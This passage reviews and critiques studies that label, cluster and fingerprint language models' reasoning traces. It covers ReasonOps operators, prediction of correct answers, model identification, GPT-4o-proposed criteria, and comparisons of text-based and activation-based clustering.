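The backtracking label has a similar problem, because most of the passages ReasonOps labels this way only check earlier work. A language model read 1,294 of them from traces on graduate-level science questions and judged that 85.4% only rechecked a single fact or calculation, 12.8% reopened part of the problem, and 1.6% abandoned the current strategy.

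Changes of strategy may still be fairly common in a long trace. If 1.6% of these passages change the strategy and a trace has 30 of them, the chance of at least one change is about 38%, assuming the passages are independent. The estimate also misses changes that begin with other words, such as "Let me try another approach". This may partly explain why algorithmic step clustering found frequent switches.

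So the operators mainly classify wording. They could still be useful, because the wording is usually somewhat related to what the model is doing, and looking up three words takes much less computation than having a language model annotate every sentence.

### Predicting correct answers

Lee, Queen and Zou used the operators to predict which traces would reach the right answer. They calculated AUROC separately for each problem and then averaged the results, so that a classifier couldn't score well just by recognising easy problems. A small transformer given only the sequence of operators scored 0.701. Counting passages that begin with "wait" gave 0.600, trace length gave 0.507, and asking the model that wrote the trace whether it was correct gave 0.512.

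The traces for each problem came from 12 models, some better than others, so a classifier could succeed by recognising which model wrote a trace. For example, if two equally common models were right 90% and 60% of the time, always ranking the first model's traces above the second's would give an AUROC of 0.70 without using any information about the reasoning in a particular trace. The paper has no baseline that uses only the model's identity. Comparing several attempts by the same model at the same problem would be a much better test.

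The results for partial traces fit this explanation. With only the first tenth of each trace, the transformer scored 0.605, which gave it more than half of its final advantage over guessing. That early part of a trace shows the model's habits but probably not most of its mistakes.

The correctness labels may also contain errors. The example trace correctly concludes that the polynomial's integer roots are 1 and −2, but the paper marks the trace as incorrect.

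Lee, Queen and Zou also compared confident operators (the first four in the table) with reflective ones (the last three). On problems that most of the models solved, confident operators outnumbered reflective ones by 44 percentage points in correct traces and by 7.5 points in incorrect ones. On problems that few models solved, there was no clear difference. They suggest that reflection helps on hard problems and harms performance on easy ones. The result for easy problems could equally arise because models produce more reflective operators when they are having difficulty with a problem.

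### Shared operators and model fingerprints

The same study found that traces are easy to match to the model that wrote them. A classifier identified the correct model out of 12 for 79.9% of traces, compared with 8.3% for guessing, and its average AUROC was 0.987. Most of its mistakes were between related models. For example, it attributed 41% of the traces from one distilled version of R1 to another distilled version.

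All seven operators appeared in every model, but in different proportions, so the models can still be told apart by how often they use each one.

The 0.987 came from a classifier with 117 features describing the sequence of operators and another 8,000 for the words near the start of each passage. Two models could use "backtracking" equally often but prefer "Wait, no" and "Wait, let me", and the 8,000 features would tell them apart. The result therefore mostly shows that models have recognisable writing habits and does not establish how much their reasoning differs.

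The evidence that the operators are universal is also weaker than it sounds. K-means assigns every opening to one of the seven clusters, and each model contributed about 3,700 traces, so we would expect every model to use each of these broad categories at least once. A stronger test would be to cluster each model's openings separately and check whether the same seven groups appear.

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for shared strategies in *Your thoughts tell who you are*. They had a language model compare traces from two reasoning models and describe the differences, then trained a classifier on those descriptions. Whenever the classifier made a mistake, the language model proposed more differences. The classifier identified which model wrote a trace 80% to 100% of the time when the two reasoning models differed substantially in size, base model or speciality.

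On the hardest science and mathematics questions, however, the classifier could distinguish models only when it used how often each strategy appeared in a trace, not just which ones appeared. This suggests that models use similar strategies on hard problems but at different rates.

Some of the differences go beyond style. When solving mathematics problems, a model trained to reason about code wrote a Python function 20% of the time, while a general model of the same size almost never did. Chen, Mao and colleagues also had small Qwen3 models summarise their own traces, add or remove steps to make them more like those of the largest Qwen3 model, and expand the edited summaries. This raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 3.3 to 5.7 percentage points for three of the four models. Expanding unedited summaries worked less well, so the edits seem to have helped.

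### Criteria proposed by a language model

Researchers can also cluster descriptions of traces rather than pieces of them. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read traces by three reasoning models and propose criteria for classifying them. Each criterion is a pair of opposites, such as top-down and bottom-up. The researchers embedded the resulting 4,057 criteria and clustered them, which gave six groups, and kept the most central criterion from each. GPT-4o then assigned every trace to one side of each of the six criteria.

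Four people found the criteria and the analyses based on them reasonable in 92% to 97% of cases, compared with 51% for an analysis that used four predefined behaviours, such as backtracking and setting subgoals. Each person assessed a different set of 25 traces, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed with one another.

The clusters also depend on how GPT-4o describes reasoning. Opposites such as inductive and deductive are standard textbook terms, and GPT-4o might have proposed many of the same ones without reading any traces, which a simple control could test. Venhoff and colleagues reduce this problem in their SAE taxonomy by forming the groups from activations before a language model names them.

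Lee, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a distilled seven-billion-parameter version of R1 on the same mathematics problems with and without five answer options. They also trained it on general-knowledge questions with answer options. The format affected the six criteria with a Cohen's d of up to 1.5, which is very large, while the effect of the subject was always below 0.2.

The model trained without answer options wrote "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 times for the model trained with them. It tended to follow one line of reasoning and check it repeatedly, while the model trained with options considered several approaches early on and wrote shorter answers. Both started from the same base model, so the format of the training questions can change the shape of a model's traces considerably, and differences between two models' traces need not reflect differences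 in ability or subject knowledge.

The comparison between subjects used only multiple-choice questions, so the subject might matter more when no options are given. Guessing among five options also earns a reward 20% of the time, which could encourage short answers for reasons unrelated to how the model searches for a solution.

They also prompted models to use the strategies that had worked best in earlier traces, and report that accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 72.7% to 79.1%. But they applied the prompts only to questions the models had first got wrong, so accuracy could not fall, and a second attempt without any advice would probably have raised it somewhat. Their comparison with randomly chosen strategies better shows how much the choice of strategy matters.

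### Text and activations from the same traces

None of these studies shows whether clustering the activations would have revealed the same patterns. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, clustered the same mathematics traces by their text and by the models' activations, using eight models and 3,800 problems. The text clustering used word counts from each trace, giving less weight to words that appear in many traces. The activation clustering used the average size of the activations in each part of the model over the trace, and an estimate of how much each part affected the text the model wrote.

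In 81.8% of the text clusters, but only 36.9% of the activation clusters, more than 70% of the traces shared a single topic, such as algebra or probability. Two language models read the five most typical traces from each activation cluster and found a shared approach in 77% and 82% of cases, compared with 11% and 6% for traces picked at random from other clusters. The researchers conclude that the text is organised by topic and the activations by approach.

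The first half of that conclusion depends on how they represented the text. Counting all the words gives a lot of weight to words like "triangle" and "probability". ReasonOps, which also uses only text, removes such words and gets clusters that have little to do with topic. The judges assessed only the activation clusters, so we don't know whether the text clusters also contained shared approaches. The control was also rather easy to beat, because the five traces nearest the centre of any cluster should have more in common than five random ones.

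Goudarzi and colleagues also asked the models to solve the same problem by different approaches. For 60% to 96% of problems, depending on the model, at least two of the resulting traces fell in different clusters. Rewording the problem usually left the trace in its original cluster, but the two results are not directly comparable. For one small Qwen model, 28% of reworded problems changed cluster. If each request for a new approach independently had the same 28% chance of changing the cluster, at least two of three traces would still fall in different clusters about 60% of the time, close to the 64% observed for that model. For Ministral-8B, the observed 94% is far higher than the rewording rate would explain.

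The activation measure also records only the sizes of activations, not their directions, so it can't detect most of the structure that probes and SAEs are used to find. Because it has one value per trace for each part of the model, it can't detect any change from step to step.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) clusters sentences written by gpt-oss-20b by their average activations and compares the clusters with text-based labels for each sentence's function. The two groupings were very different, with a normalised mutual information of 0.131, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that each grouping determines the other. However, one cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences in which the model committed to an action, against 5.9% of other sentences at the same position in the trace.

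Low agreement doesn't show which grouping is better, and text clusters can be poor too. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), clusters based on the words of 2,000 traces were barely separated and didn't match the strategies a language model had identified in the same traces. Researchers usually have to read the text to interpret activation clusters. Yu and colleagues, for example, named theirs by reading the steps in each one.

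Semantic step clustering and activation methods can also fail in opposite ways. If a model writes "There are 15 multiples of 2" once as a new result and once as a check, semantic step clustering will put both sentences in the same node. Their activations will differ because the context differs, so an activation method could separate them, but it might also separate two sentences that have the same function just because one comes later in the trace.
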